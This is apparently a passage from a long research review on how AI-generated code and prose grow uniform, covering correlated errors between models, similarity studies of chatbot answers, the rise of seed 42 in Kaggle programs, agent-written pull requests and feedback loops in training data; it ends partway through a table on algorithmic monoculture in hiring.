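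A reviewing model's capability matters more than how different it is from the model it reviews, as some arithmetic shows. If two models each accept a share *p* of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, they both accept a given false claim with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 20% and a correlation of 0.36, that is 9.8%. Cutting the correlation to 0.26 lowers it to 8.2%, while halving *p* instead lowers it to 4.2%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, also found that lowering the correlation helped little in practice. They used small classifiers that read a model's internal numbers to judge whether a claim is true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier,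 that share rose slightly.

### Popular mistakes

*Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2025) uses the term "popularity trap" for picking the candidate programs that most resemble the rest. In the study, ten fairly small models each proposed ten repairs for each of 525 bugs in Java projects. The researchers kept ten of the 100 candidates for each bug and counted the bug as fixed if any of the ten passed its tests.

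| How the ten candidates were chosen | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Most similar to the others | 25 |
| One from each model | 97 |
| As different from one another as possible | 164 |
| All 100 candidates | 205 |

The best single model fixed 112. The gap between 25 and 164 overstates the danger of following the majority, because ten near-copies amount to only one attempt. The researchers also compared the candidates' text, so two repairs that behave identically could count as different. On a set of contest problems, choosing for variety did slightly worse than taking one candidate from each model, but choosing for similarity still did far worse than either.

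A plain vote among models can also fail when many of them make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

### Checks that do not rest on a model's opinion

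Testing code on real data can still expose a shared assumption. The clinic could find the fault in its function by running the function on its existing patient list, without consulting another model. If 4,000 patients have 3,700 addresses between them, some lookups must return the wrong person.

Real data can expose any assumption that the records contradict, but somebody has to compare the results with what should have happened, because choosing the wrong patient can produce a plausible result instead of an obvious crash. Data can't expose an assumption that shaped the records, such as an old form's rule that every patient must have a surname.

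Past human mistakes can also help a model write tests. When Ma and colleagues gave a model both correct and incorrect human programs for each problem, its tests caught 90.6% of wrong programs, compared with 81.1% for random inputs. Both sets of tests took their expected answers from a program known to be correct, which a clinic, unlike a contest organiser, usually doesn't have. The gain would probably also be smaller for tasks where nobody has collected the typical mistakes.

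A formal proof covers every possible input instead of a sample. Someone writes a specification, which states mathematically what the program must do, and a proof checker, which is an ordinary program, confirms each step of an argument that the code meets it. A model can write the argument without weakening the check, since the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. This would catch the coding agents' circle mistake in the launch task if the specification required the smallest circle that contains the points. It would catch the clinic's fault if the specification required every patient's address to lead to that patient alone, because no proof of that exists when two patients share an address. But if the specification assumes that all addresses are different, the checker accepts the proof and the daughter's appointment still ends up in the wrong record.

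Only someone who knows the clinic can say whether that premise is true. The receptionist has probably booked dozens of children under a parent's address and would mention it if asked. Talking to her can also reveal that the program solves the wrong problem, which neither records nor proofs will do. She is less likely to spot a rounding error, or anything that she takes for granted herself. If a model that treats addresses as unique writes the questions for her, it probably won't include one about shared addresses. Asking her to go through last week's bookings one by one avoids this problem. Even then, she can't describe the people who gave up on the form and never reached the clinic.

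## Is generated prose as uniform as generated code?

The clinic can test its booking program on old records, but it has no such test for the welcome letter it asks a model to write. Researchers also lack such a test for prose, so they can't discard the failures and count the different kinds that remain, as they do with programs. Instead, they mostly measure how similar all the answers are.

### Metaphors about time

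Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 requests from chatbot users that have many good answers, such as requests for a motto or a product description. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, and each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1. They then measured the similarity of each pair of answers using an embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers. Identical answers score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0.

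For the 25 models that the study reports in detail, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", although both come from one company.

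A similarity of 0.8 looks extreme beside the 0.1 to 0.2 scored by answers to different requests, but two answers about time will be more alike than an answer about time and one about oxygen, whoever writes them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter baseline of paired answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Among all of one model's answers to a request, about 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to add variety. Some excess similarity therefore remains, but far less than the original comparison implied.

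Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label what each answer compared time to. Of the answers from 43 of the original models, 90% compared it to a river. That is very uniform, but not necessarily amplification, because the metaphor is at least as old as Heraclitus and nobody knows how many people would choose it today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying people online to write metaphors, but gave up because they suspected models had written most of the submissions.

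### Models and people on the same tasks

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to seven models from seven developers and to 102 people. The table shows the average distance between two participants' answers, which is 1 minus their similarity.

| Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| List unusual uses for an object, such as a fork | 0.459 | 0.738 |
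| Write a chain of words, each suggested by the last | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| List ten words as unrelated as possible | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models did about as well as the people. Their average originality score for unusual uses was 0.711, against 0.696 for people. Someone who asks a model for other uses for a fork will probably be satisfied with the list, and will only discover how similar it is to other people's lists by comparing them. Switching to another company's model may not help much. Five Llama models differed from one another about as much as unrelated models did, though a test with so few models could miss a modest difference.

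Part of the gap comes from phrasing and length. When Wenger and Kenett compared only single-word uses, the models scored 0.708 and the people 0.850, which halves the gap.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids the problem by asking for one word and counting exact matches. Parikh gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees. When asked just to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models with American students who had listed examples around 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. One exception was countries, where two thirds of the students named the United States and the models hardly ever did.

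The comparison is rough because the students were a narrow group and were listing as many examples as they could. A broader group would probably have been even more varied.

These results look like amplification, because *q*, the top answer's share of the output, is well above *p*, its share among people. But the models often amplify a different answer from the one people prefer. In the 14 categories with full human data, Parikh counted each model's most frequent answer as its vote, and the answer with the most votes matched the students' top answer in only five. Word frequency doesn't explain the winning answers either. "Potato" is more common in English text than "carrot", yet it made up only four of 828 vegetable answers. If models had drawn from their pooled answers in proportion to each word's frequency, the winning answer's share would have averaged 12% instead of 63%. This doesn't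 rule out inheritance, since a word's overall frequency is a poor guide to how often writers use it as an example of a vegetable.

Models with published training stages give a better idea of the cause. Parikh took the six or so most popular answers in each category and checked how base models ranked them. The base models already ranked the overall winner first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Training on examples then made the largest difference. In the biggest of these models, a version of Olmo 3, the winners' share of answers rose from 23% to 54%, although part of this rise came from the model learning to answer the question at all. The preference seems to come from pretraining and become stronger during post-training.

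The same base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but after training on examples it chose the word 14% of the time. The word is rare in those examples, but some of them include an artificial tool that returns random words, and "serendipity" is the word it returns most often. Parikh treats this link as a correlation. If the tool's output did cause the habit, the habit came from text made for training models, not from any organisation's documents.

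### Are the answers growing more alike?

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) queried 69 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026, and analysed the 68 that returned usable answers. Each model answered Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests once and listed unusual uses for ten objects. The study sorted the models into nine groups by release date and measured the distance between answers from different providers within each group.

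For unusual uses, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first group to below 0.40 in the last. The fitted line drops by 0.014 per group, which adds up to roughly a fifth of the starting distance over the whole period. For the 100 everyday requests, the distance fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, a tiny drop of about 4%. Both lines sloped downwards in all 1,000 repeats of the analysis with different selections of models, so the direction is fairly secure for these data.

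Longer answers could explain some of the similarity. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) found that models from 2026 write far more words than those from 2024, and Wenger and Kenett warn that longer answers can score as more alike. Patel and colleagues did not control for length.

Parikh's one-word answers don't have this problem, and they show no general trend once he separates small models from large ones. Later GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more typical answers, while some newer Claude models moved away from the consensus. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* reports that newer models use less varied grammar and vocabulary than older ones, while *New York Times* articles changed little. However, the newer models in that comparison had been post-trained to follow instructions and the older ones had not, so this is weak evidence of a trend among the assistants people use.

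### Is the common voice a corporate one?

The Qwen motto sounds like corporate marketing, and many readers think generated prose in general does too. They may be right, but none of the studies below tests this.

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of styles in *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024). They gave six models the first 500 words or so of thousands of human texts and asked for 500 more in the same style. They counted 66 grammatical and stylistic features in the models' continuations and in the real ones. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "he left the room, closing the door", 5.3 times as often as people did, and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often.

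Dense, noun-heavy prose resembles official reports, but it also resembles journal articles. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found half as many pronouns in essays written with models as in essays people wrote without them, and describes the shift as a move towards academic writing. Other features fit the corporate description poorly. GPT-4o used the passive without a named agent, as in "mistakes were made", about half as often as people did. It used "tapestry" and "camaraderie" more than 150 times as often, and these words are more typical of sentimental fiction than of corporate reports.

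The claim that models have a corporate voice is based on impressions. Reinhart and colleagues compared the models' prose with academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs and scripts, but not with press releases, annual reports or staff handbooks, so their results can't show whether generated prose is closer to company writing than to other kinds.

Their results count against company documents as the direct cause of the exaggerated style. The two base models they tested, both versions of Llama 3, used most features at close to human rates, and the style appeared in the post-trained versions. The cause may be raters' tastes or the kinds of task in the training examples. If the style comes from an institution, it is most likely the AI company that chose the examples and instructed the raters.

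The phrase "the common voice" also overstates how alike models sound. A classifier using only Reinhart and colleagues' features picked the right source out of seven for 66% of texts, compared with 14% by chance, and most of its mistakes were between two sizes of the same model. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that reviews by six models formed separate clusters, each with its own style. Models can word a shared idea differently, as when one calls time a patient river and another calls it a river that never turns back.

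The corporate claim would not be hard to test. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) measures the distance between generated and human prose on established scales of style, relative to the normal variation between neighbouring passages of human text. A researcher could add press releases and handbooks to the human texts and see which genre is closest to the models' answers to neutral requests.

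### Fashionable advice

Models could also reproduce what organisations believe, whatever style they write in. Researchers led by Esade Business School in Barcelona tested this with management questions and summarised the work in the *Harvard Business Review*. They ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to a *Fortune* news report, *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026). Each scenario offered two courses of action, such as using technology to take over workers' tasks or to support workers.

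The models usually favoured the same side, although the researchers expected advice based on the details of each case to vary. In many cases, the models still favoured that side when the researchers reworded the request or asked for pros and cons. It tended to be the side with the more fashionable vocabulary, such as "augmentation".

This is the closest that research on prose has come to the claim about organisations' assumptions, but it leaves two gaps. The *Fortune* report mentions no comparison with human managers or consultants, who might well have clustered too, as DiMaggio and Powell's account of why organisations resemble one another would predict. The researchers also suggest that models absorb the positive and negative associations of business terms from the web, social media and news. That may be true, but it is an inference, and they don't report testing it by changing the training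 text. If they are right, much of the influence comes from people who write about companies, and less from the companies' own documents.

The answer that models cluster on may also be good advice. Supporting workers may be the better choice in most of the scenarios, and the test can't show which choices would have succeeded. McBride's *Mean Articulation Machines* (2026) argues, mainly on conceptual grounds, that models are sensitive to how often patterns occur in their training data, and tries to identify the strategic tasks they can do reliably. Models may have difficulty finding a position that competitors don't already occupy. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) cites earlier benchmarks in which models wrote coherent strategies but had trouble making them distinctive.

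### A sum, a form letter and a story

Whether uniformity matters depends on what the user asked for. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) divides requests into eight types and specifies what counts as a real difference between two answers in each. For a sum, every answer should give the same total, but two explanations may still differ usefully if they reach it by different methods. For a story, a real difference means another plot, setting or point of view, and swapping "river" for "stream" doesn't count.

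Uniformity does little harm in form letters. A patient reading an appointment reminder wants the date and the place, and a familiar layout makes them easier to find. Nearly identical letters from every clinic become a problem if the shared template contains a mistake, such as a greeting that requires a surname when some patients don't have one.

Uniformity harms a story more than it harms code, because part of a story's value is that the reader hasn't heard it before. Business strategies also lose some of their value when competitors share them. Advice to move upmarket may suit any one café on a street, but it's much less useful if all five cafés follow it.

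In a small study, Jain and colleagues asked 22 people to judge whether pairs of GPT-4o's answers differed in a meaningful way. The judges agreed 99% of the time on questions with one right answer, but only 74% on creative writing. Language models given the differences that counted for each task matched the judges' verdicts better than an embedding model did, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 compared with 0.78. This gap is a reason to treat the embedding scores of Jiang, Wenger, Patel and their colleagues as approximate.

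### What testing changes

Generated prose and generated code are uniform in similar ways. In both, a single model produces similar outputs, using other companies' models adds less variety than one might hope, and training on examples often causes much of the loss of variety.

It is harder to say whether generated prose or generated code is more uniform. In DivAlgo's programming problems, the pooled programs of 24 models had a little under half the variety of the human ones. In Parikh's 14 categories with full human data, the models' votes were equivalent to 2.2 equally common answers, about a quarter of the students' 8.9. These fractions don't show that prose is more uniform, because the programming figure includes differences in style, while Parikh's counts only exact words and comes from categories that mostly have an obvious favourite.

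The clearest difference between code and prose is that code can be tested. Tests showed that some of the variety lost from generated code was only broken programs. There is no such test for metaphors, so no one knows how much of the variety missing from generated prose, if any, is bad writing.

Tests also give unusual code a better chance than unusual prose during training, because a rare method only has to pass the tests, while an unusual metaphor has to please raters. Tests help in the same way when someone uses a model. A programmer can request 20 programs and use tests to discard the bad ones, but someone who requests 20 stories has to read them all.

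Uniformity is also harder to notice in prose than in code. A fault shared by a thousand programs eventually causes a failure, and the owners investigate. If a thousand clinics send welcome letters with the same opening sentence, nothing fails, and each clinic normally sees only its own letter.

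## Is the work that people publish becoming more alike?

Similar drafts from a model make the finished work similar only where people leave the choices to the model. If a thousand clinics ask a model for a welcome letter, they get similar drafts, but their patients see only the letters that the clinics send. One manager may add directions to the car park, another may cut the draft to three lines, and a third may have told the model to follow last year's letter.

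In the invented sign-up form example, 70% of existing forms required both names, and a model that amplified the pattern required them 95% of the time. If half of all programmers leave the name boxes to the model and the rest choose as people did before, 82.5% of new forms will require both names (0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 70). If nine in ten leave it to the model, the share will be 92.5%. Published work should therefore converge most in the details that nobody thinks about, because programmers leave those to the model.

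### Seed 42

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) looked for this convergence in 61,565 Python programs published between 2019 and mid-2026. The programs came from 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where contestants compete to make the most accurate predictions from the same data. Burtch left out entries that were copies of other people's.

Many of the programs set a random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices so that anyone who reruns it gets the same result. Almost any number works, but programmers have long liked 42, the answer to everything in Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The share of programs with a seed that used 42 as a seed at least once rose from about 42% when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 to 91.9% by May 2026.

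Before ChatGPT, the share was already growing by 0.31 percentage points a month. Burtch's text gives the later growth as 0.92 points a month, but his table lists 0.92 as the change in monthly growth, which makes the total about 1.23. The higher figure also fits the outcome better, since it would have brought the share to about 94% by May 2026, and the lower one only to about 81%.

The use of 42 as a random seed looks like a case of amplification in finished work, though the habit has nothing to do with any company. The number was a programmers' joke, and it was also GPT-4o's usual answer when Jang and colleagues asked for a random number. In a separate sample of machine-learning projects on GitHub, the share of files setting a random seed that used 42 rose above 70% in early 2026.

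It is less clear how much of the rise came from models. Burtch trained a classifier to recognise the comments that models write, which contestants often leave in their code. Among programs by the same person, and allowing for the contest, those at the top of the classifier's scale were 12.5 percentage points more likely to have a 42 than those at the bottom. The overall share rose by almost 50 points, but the classifier found models' comments in only about 17% of programs by mid-2026. The classifier misses contestants who delete the comments, so the true effect may be much larger. But contestants also learn from one another's published programs, so a number that first came from a model could have spread further through copying.

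### Wording and approach

Burtch then measured whether entries to the same contest were becoming more alike in general. He compared wording by counting the words and pairs of neighbouring words in the code, giving less weight to those that many programs contain. He compared approach with an embedding model trained to find code that does a similar job. He tested both measures on 25 artificial programs that combined five prediction methods with five ways of naming variables. Programs with the same method but different names were 0.75 apart in wording and 0.03 apart in approach. Programs with different methods but the same names were 0.10 apart in wording and 0.27 apart in approach. He removed the comments and hid the seeds before measuring the real programs, so 42 could not affect the result.

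The table shows each measure's level when ChatGPT came out and how its monthly trend changed afterwards. The number of directions is an effective count of the independent ways in which 50 programs differ. It is calculated similarly to the Vendi score.

| | Wording | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between programs | 0.777 | 0.556 |
| Change in its monthly trend | −0.0017 | −0.0007 (not significant) |
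| Number of directions | 33.5 | 25.2 |
| Change in its monthly trend | −0.160 | +0.044 (not significant) |

Over three and a half years, the change in the wording trend adds up to about 9% of the starting distance. The change in the approach trend adds up to about 5%, which could be chance. The margin of error for approach includes a convergence as fast as the one in wording, so the distances alone are weak evidence that approaches stayed varied. The number of directions is better evidence, because its margin of error rules out a fall anywhere near as steep as the one in wording.

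Burtch also compared contests. Where the share of programs with models' comments was ten points higher, the average distance in wording was 0.017 lower. The distance in approach was also 0.009 lower, a statistically significant difference, although the number of directions in approach did not differ significantly. The lower distance in approach qualifies the paper's conclusion that approaches remain diverse. An effect of this size would be hard to see in the trend over time, because the detected share rose by only about 16 points, which would lower the distance in approach by about 0.014.

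Newcomers who let a model do everything might have caused the convergence in wording, so Burtch repeated the analysis with only people who had entered a contest before ChatGPT existed. Their programs also became more similar to other entrants' in wording, by 0.032, but hardly more similar in approach.

Burtch attributes the convergence to delegation. Contestants tell the model which prediction method to use but rarely what to call the variables or how to load the data, so the model fills in its defaults. The evidence supports this explanation, because the names of variables and libraries and the commands for loading data and drawing charts became more alike, while the commands that call prediction methods did not. But Burtch had no record of what anyone asked a model, so his explanation is still a guess.

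If Burtch is right, the result will not apply to every kind of programming. Kaggle contestants have a reason to choose the method themselves, because an entry that uses the same method as everyone else's is unlikely to win. A clinic manager does not want an unusual booking page and may let the agent choose the whole approach. Burtch expects more convergence in routine work like this.

He also found a hint that similarity may be harmful. Kaggle ranks entries on one part of the data during a contest and on a hidden part at the end, and programs that fit the first part too closely drop when the final scores appear. In 129 contests, the drop tended to be larger where the published programs were more alike, even though he measured it only for teams that had published nothing. A typical contest with similar programs did no worse than one with varied programs, but severe drops were about twice as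 common among the contests with the most similar programs. Contests differ mainly because their tasks differ, and changes over time accounted for very little of the variation in similarity. A task with small or awkward data could easily produce both similar programs and a large drop, whether or not anyone used language models.

### Programmers with and without a model

An experiment can separate the effect of the model from everything else that changed after 2022. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026) gave 20 university students four programming tasks each, two with GitHub Copilot running GPT-4.1 and two without. Half of the tasks were to devise an algorithm that met a time or memory limit, and half were to design an application, such as a calendar that handles clashing appointments.

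With the model, 32 of 40 solutions were fully correct, compared with 18 of 40 without it. The correct solutions to the algorithm tasks were also more alike with the model. Their average distance from one another was 45% lower. On the design tasks, the average distance was 15% higher with the model, but the difference was not statistically significant. The distance was higher on some of the four tasks and lower on others.

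The algorithm result is based on very few programs. The researchers assigned tasks at random, and two of the four algorithm tasks had only one person in one of the groups, which left nothing to compare. On one of the other two, only two people used the model. Seven of the unassisted answers were in plain language or rough outline, and an embedding model may place an outline far from a working program even if the idea is the same. By a simple count, people produced nine distinct ideas without the model and six with it on the algorithm tasks, and 11 without it and 13 with it on the design tasks. Neither difference was significant.

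Students without the model also had no web search or documentation, so the experiment compares using a model with having no help at all. Programmers who looked up the same popular answer on a forum might also have written similar code.

Saghi and colleagues used the same embedding model as Burtch, so the choice of measure does not explain why approaches converged in one study and showed no clear trend in the other. Delegation might explain the difference. Some students pasted the whole task into Copilot, and one said afterwards that they hadn't needed to think about anything. When students came up with the idea and let the model write the solution, their solutions contained more unique ideas than when they let the model do both. But the students chose how to work, and those who already had ideas may have been more likely to keep that part for themselves. Several complained that Copilot returned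 a finished program when they had asked only for suggestions, and that reshaping it felt harder than accepting it.

### Published prose

Earlier research on prose found a similar split between the individual and the group. In 2024, Doshi and Hauser reported an experiment with the models of the time, in which ideas from a model made each person's story more creative but made the stories more alike as a set. Burtch cites Sourati and colleagues (2026), who found that writing styles on social media, in the news and in scientific papers have generally become less varied since ChatGPT's release.

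Burtch objects that a narrower style need not mean narrower ideas, since two people can use the same phrases to argue opposite things. He points to an experiment in which ChatGPT polished students' solutions without making their ideas more alike. The objection is fair, but a narrower style is still a loss in a letter or a story, where the wording is a large part of what the reader gets. The trend, which starts in late 2022, could also have other causes, such as changes in who posts and where.

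People's incentives probably matter at least as much for prose as for code. Schaeffer and colleagues paid online workers to write metaphors that nobody was going to rank against each other, and the workers seem to have left the writing entirely to language models.

### Do people take over models' mistakes?

Finished work can also share models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, by Theodor Spiro, found that three models' forecasting errors were closely correlated, then tested whether those errors had passed to people. Spiro took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out from Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the chances of future events. For each question, he compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first forecast after 1 February 2023 to see whether it had moved towards the models' answer.

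The crowd's forecasts had moved towards the models' forecasts, but they had also moved towards what eventually happened, as forecasts do when news comes in. After allowing for that, the study estimated that the crowd had closed about 0.23 points of every ten-point gap between itself and the models, with a margin of error from −0.27 to 0.73. Because it had so few questions, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

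The timing is a bigger problem than the sample, because Spiro took the models' forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, none of which was available in February 2023. The crowd was also far more accurate than any of the three, so its members would have had little reason to copy them. The test shows that expert forecasters' mistakes did not become more like those of later models in the first few months after ChatGPT's release, which is only slightly reassuring.

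A second result bears more directly on inheritance. The crowd's forecasts from before ChatGPT tended to overestimate the chances of events most in the same subjects as the models' forecasts did. Across five subjects, their average errors had a correlation of 0.87, and both were most overconfident about technology. The models also overestimated in economics and health, where the crowd's average error was close to zero. Spiro concludes that the models had learned human biases from their training text. This is plausible, but five subjects are very few, and both sets of errors were measured against the same outcomes. If an unusual number of predicted technologies failed to arrive, the crowd and the models would both look overconfident about technology, even if the models had not learned this bias from people.

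### When models learn from models' work

Published code and prose can become training text for later models. If that text is less varied than before, the next model learns from a narrower range of examples, and a small loss of variety could grow from one generation of models to the next.

Rare methods can disappear this way even if models are not biased towards common ones. Suppose that, of ten programs that print a greeting, six use f-strings, three use plus signs and one uses `format`. A model learns these rates exactly and writes ten new programs, and the next model learns only from those ten. Each new program has a 10% chance of using `format`, so there is a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance that none does. In that case the second model has never seen `format` and cannot write it, and neither can any model after it. Because a lost method cannot return, only one method is left after enough generations.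 There is a 60% chance that it will be the f-string, but it could be any of the three.

Real collections of programs are much larger, so common methods are unlikely to disappear, but the rarest still can. A method used by only one program in a million has a 37% chance of being absent from the next million, whereas one used by a hundred is almost certain to appear again.

Amplification has the same effect much faster, and it doesn't depend on chance. The next table ignores random variation and uses the earlier example, in which preference tuning cubes each method's share. In the middle column, each model after the first learns only from the previous model's programs. In the last column, half of each later model's training text is human programs in the original proportions.

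| Training text of | Only the last model's programs | Half human programs |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 60 / 30 / 10 | 60 / 30 / 10 |
| Second model | 89 / 11 / 0.4 | 74 / 21 / 5 |
| Third model | 99.8 / 0.2 / 0.00001 | 79 / 16 / 5 |
| Fourth model | 100 / 0 / 0 | 80 / 15 / 5 |

(The figures are percentages for f-strings, plus signs and `format`.)

Human programs keep `format` at 5% of the training text indefinitely, so a later developer with a different training method could still bring it back. However, they do not stop the amplification. The fourth model in the last column still writes f-strings more than 99% of the time, because its tuning cubes the shares. Old human code also preserves only old methods, so an archive from 2022 contains nothing about a library that came out in 2026.

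*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) names a loop of this kind as one risk of generated code, but it counts agents and does not test the loop. The example also leaves out the people in between, who discard programs that fail, edit others and publish only some of the rest. Their choices could preserve rare methods or remove them faster. A more direct version of the loop already exists in post-training, where one Olmo 3 model lost most of its variety after training on examples from two other models.

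### How much public code do models write?

The size of the feedback depends on how much new text models write. Estimates for code differ widely because researchers count different things. Some base their estimates on the code itself. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites such an estimate for Python functions by American contributors to GitHub, and *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) gives one for scripting languages such as Python and JavaScript.

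Others look for traces that coding agents leave, such as a signature or a settings file. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers a million projects that much other software depends on, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI research. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports a figure that GitHub published for its whole platform.

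| What the estimate covers | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions by US contributors | End of 2024 | 29–30% | *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* |
| Code in scripting languages | Mid-2025 | About 38% | *AI Code in the Wild* |
| Pull requests to critical open-source projects | May 2026 | 10% | AI World |
| Pull requests to open-source AI projects | Mid-2026 | 17% | *Comprehension Audits* |
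| All pull requests on GitHub | September 2026 | Over 40% | EconoTimes |

The latest figure, for March 2026, was 17%, more than double the figure six months earlier. GitHub's activity totals generally include private projects, so this is not a share of public code. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, adds that the figure counts changes whose first draft came from an agent GitHub could detect, not lines of code.

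Estimates of agent use based on traces are almost certainly too low. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in public projects up to late 2025, and the most common method, searching for the agent's own account, would have found 3.3% of them. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* reports that the median commit that looked human added ten lines in older projects and 29 in new ones. The paper suggests that agents that left no signature may explain the difference, since people are unlikely to have suddenly begun writing three times as much.

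The same paper found traces of agents in 72% of active projects started since late August 2025, compared with 26% of older ones. One developer had created more new projects with such traces than Microsoft had. If a later model learns from those projects, one person's instructions to an agent could influence it as much as a large company's habits, which makes it even harder to tell who wrote the training text.

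These figures describe new work, so they don't measure the share of generated code in a training collection. A collection also contains decades of older code, and developers delete copies and filter the rest. People also still contribute a lot. In the critical projects, pull requests without a detected agent rose from about 300,000 to 400,000 within a few months, then fell for two months in a row, though models probably helped with many of those too.

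How much people change code before they publish it is harder to measure. Reviewers can replace defaults only in changes they open, and *Comprehension Audits* used reviews as a rough guide to human attention. It found that people reviewed less as signs of automation increased. Another person had formally reviewed fewer than 30% of the pull requests from contributors who run fleets of agents. For other contributors, the gap in review between work with and without AI disappeared once the analysis gave each person equal weight.

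### Do new languages and libraries lose ground?

Gu and colleagues describe how models could hold back new tools. A popular programming language has more public code, so models write it better, so more people choose it, and their code adds to its lead. They call this a Matthew effect, in which the rich get richer, and suggest that beginners in particular may pick the languages where models help most.

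The ranking of languages on GitHub is still changing. TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with stricter checks, overtook Python and JavaScript in August 2025 to become the most used language there, according to GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built*. *Agentic Very Much!* compares the languages of older and newer projects that use agents.

| Language | Older projects | Newer projects |
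|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 21.4% | 30.7% |
| Python | 14.1% | 20.3% |
| Rust | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| Java | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| C++ | 2.9% | 1.3% |

Java's fall is hard to explain by a simple Matthew effect, because programmers have published Java for three decades and models have been trained on an enormous amount of it. Rust doubled its share with far less public code, perhaps because its automatic checks help agents. Agents may therefore favour languages that suit them, as well as common ones.

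The table can't show that agents caused any of this, since all the projects in it use agents. Many of the newer projects are also about AI tools, a field where few people wrote Java to begin with. Even Rust and TypeScript have been in use for more than ten years, so their success is weak evidence about how a new language with no public code would do.

Libraries may be a greater worry than languages, because programmers usually know which language a project is in but may never notice which library the model imported. In the Kaggle programs, library names were among the parts of the code that converged most. That fits a Matthew effect, but contestants could also have converged on a good new library, since Burtch's measure covers the similarity of their choices and not the age of the libraries.

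New libraries may also receive less support when people get their code from a model. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* argues that these people have less direct contact with the projects behind the code, and that many open-source projects depend on such contact for their rewards. A well-known library can rely on its reputation for a while, but a new one whose users never visit its website may struggle to find the sponsors or contributors it needs to become well known.

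A cleaner test would compare libraries released just before a popular model's training cut-off with those released just after it. The model can suggest the later libraries only if it looks them up, whereas the earlier ones may already be in its training text. If models slow the adoption of new tools, the later libraries should gain users more slowly than the earlier ones until the next model comes out, and then catch up.

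## When is variety worth having, and how can it be obtained?

Programmers often have a good reason to pick the library that everyone else uses, because its faults are more likely to have been found already. Suppose a fault affects one user in 10,000. If the library has 100 users, there is only about a 1% chance that anyone has encountered the fault. If it has a million, about a hundred people have encountered it, and one of them has probably reported it. An obscure library may therefore be riskier even if it is better written.

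Familiar code also saves people work. A reviewer who has seen the same layout many times can concentrate on what is new, and a clinic that loses its programmer will replace her more easily if she used Django than if she wrote her own framework. Code is familiar because the choices in it are common, so even an arbitrary convention saves work. Nobody would gain, for example, if every programmer picked a different random seed.

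Variety is worth having when people depend on the alternatives being different, as they do with backup programs. In a search for a faster algorithm, people learn little from twenty attempts that use the same method. A customer who has only one name can leave a shop whose form rejects it, but not if every other shop uses the same form. One attacker can also exploit a weakness that many shops share. Most of these harms fall on someone other than the person who made the choice, so individually sensible choices can add up to a bad result.

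### How better software can make hiring worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove a result of this kind about hiring. An example with invented figures shows how it works. Two firms each want one programmer. One applicant, Ana, is outstanding, and the others are about equally good. A firm that reads the applications itself overlooks Ana 40% of the time. Screening software overlooks her 20% of the time, but it gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. The firms hire one after the other, in random order. The table shows one firm's chance of getting Ana.

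| | Other firm reads applications itself | Other firm uses the software |
|---|---|---|
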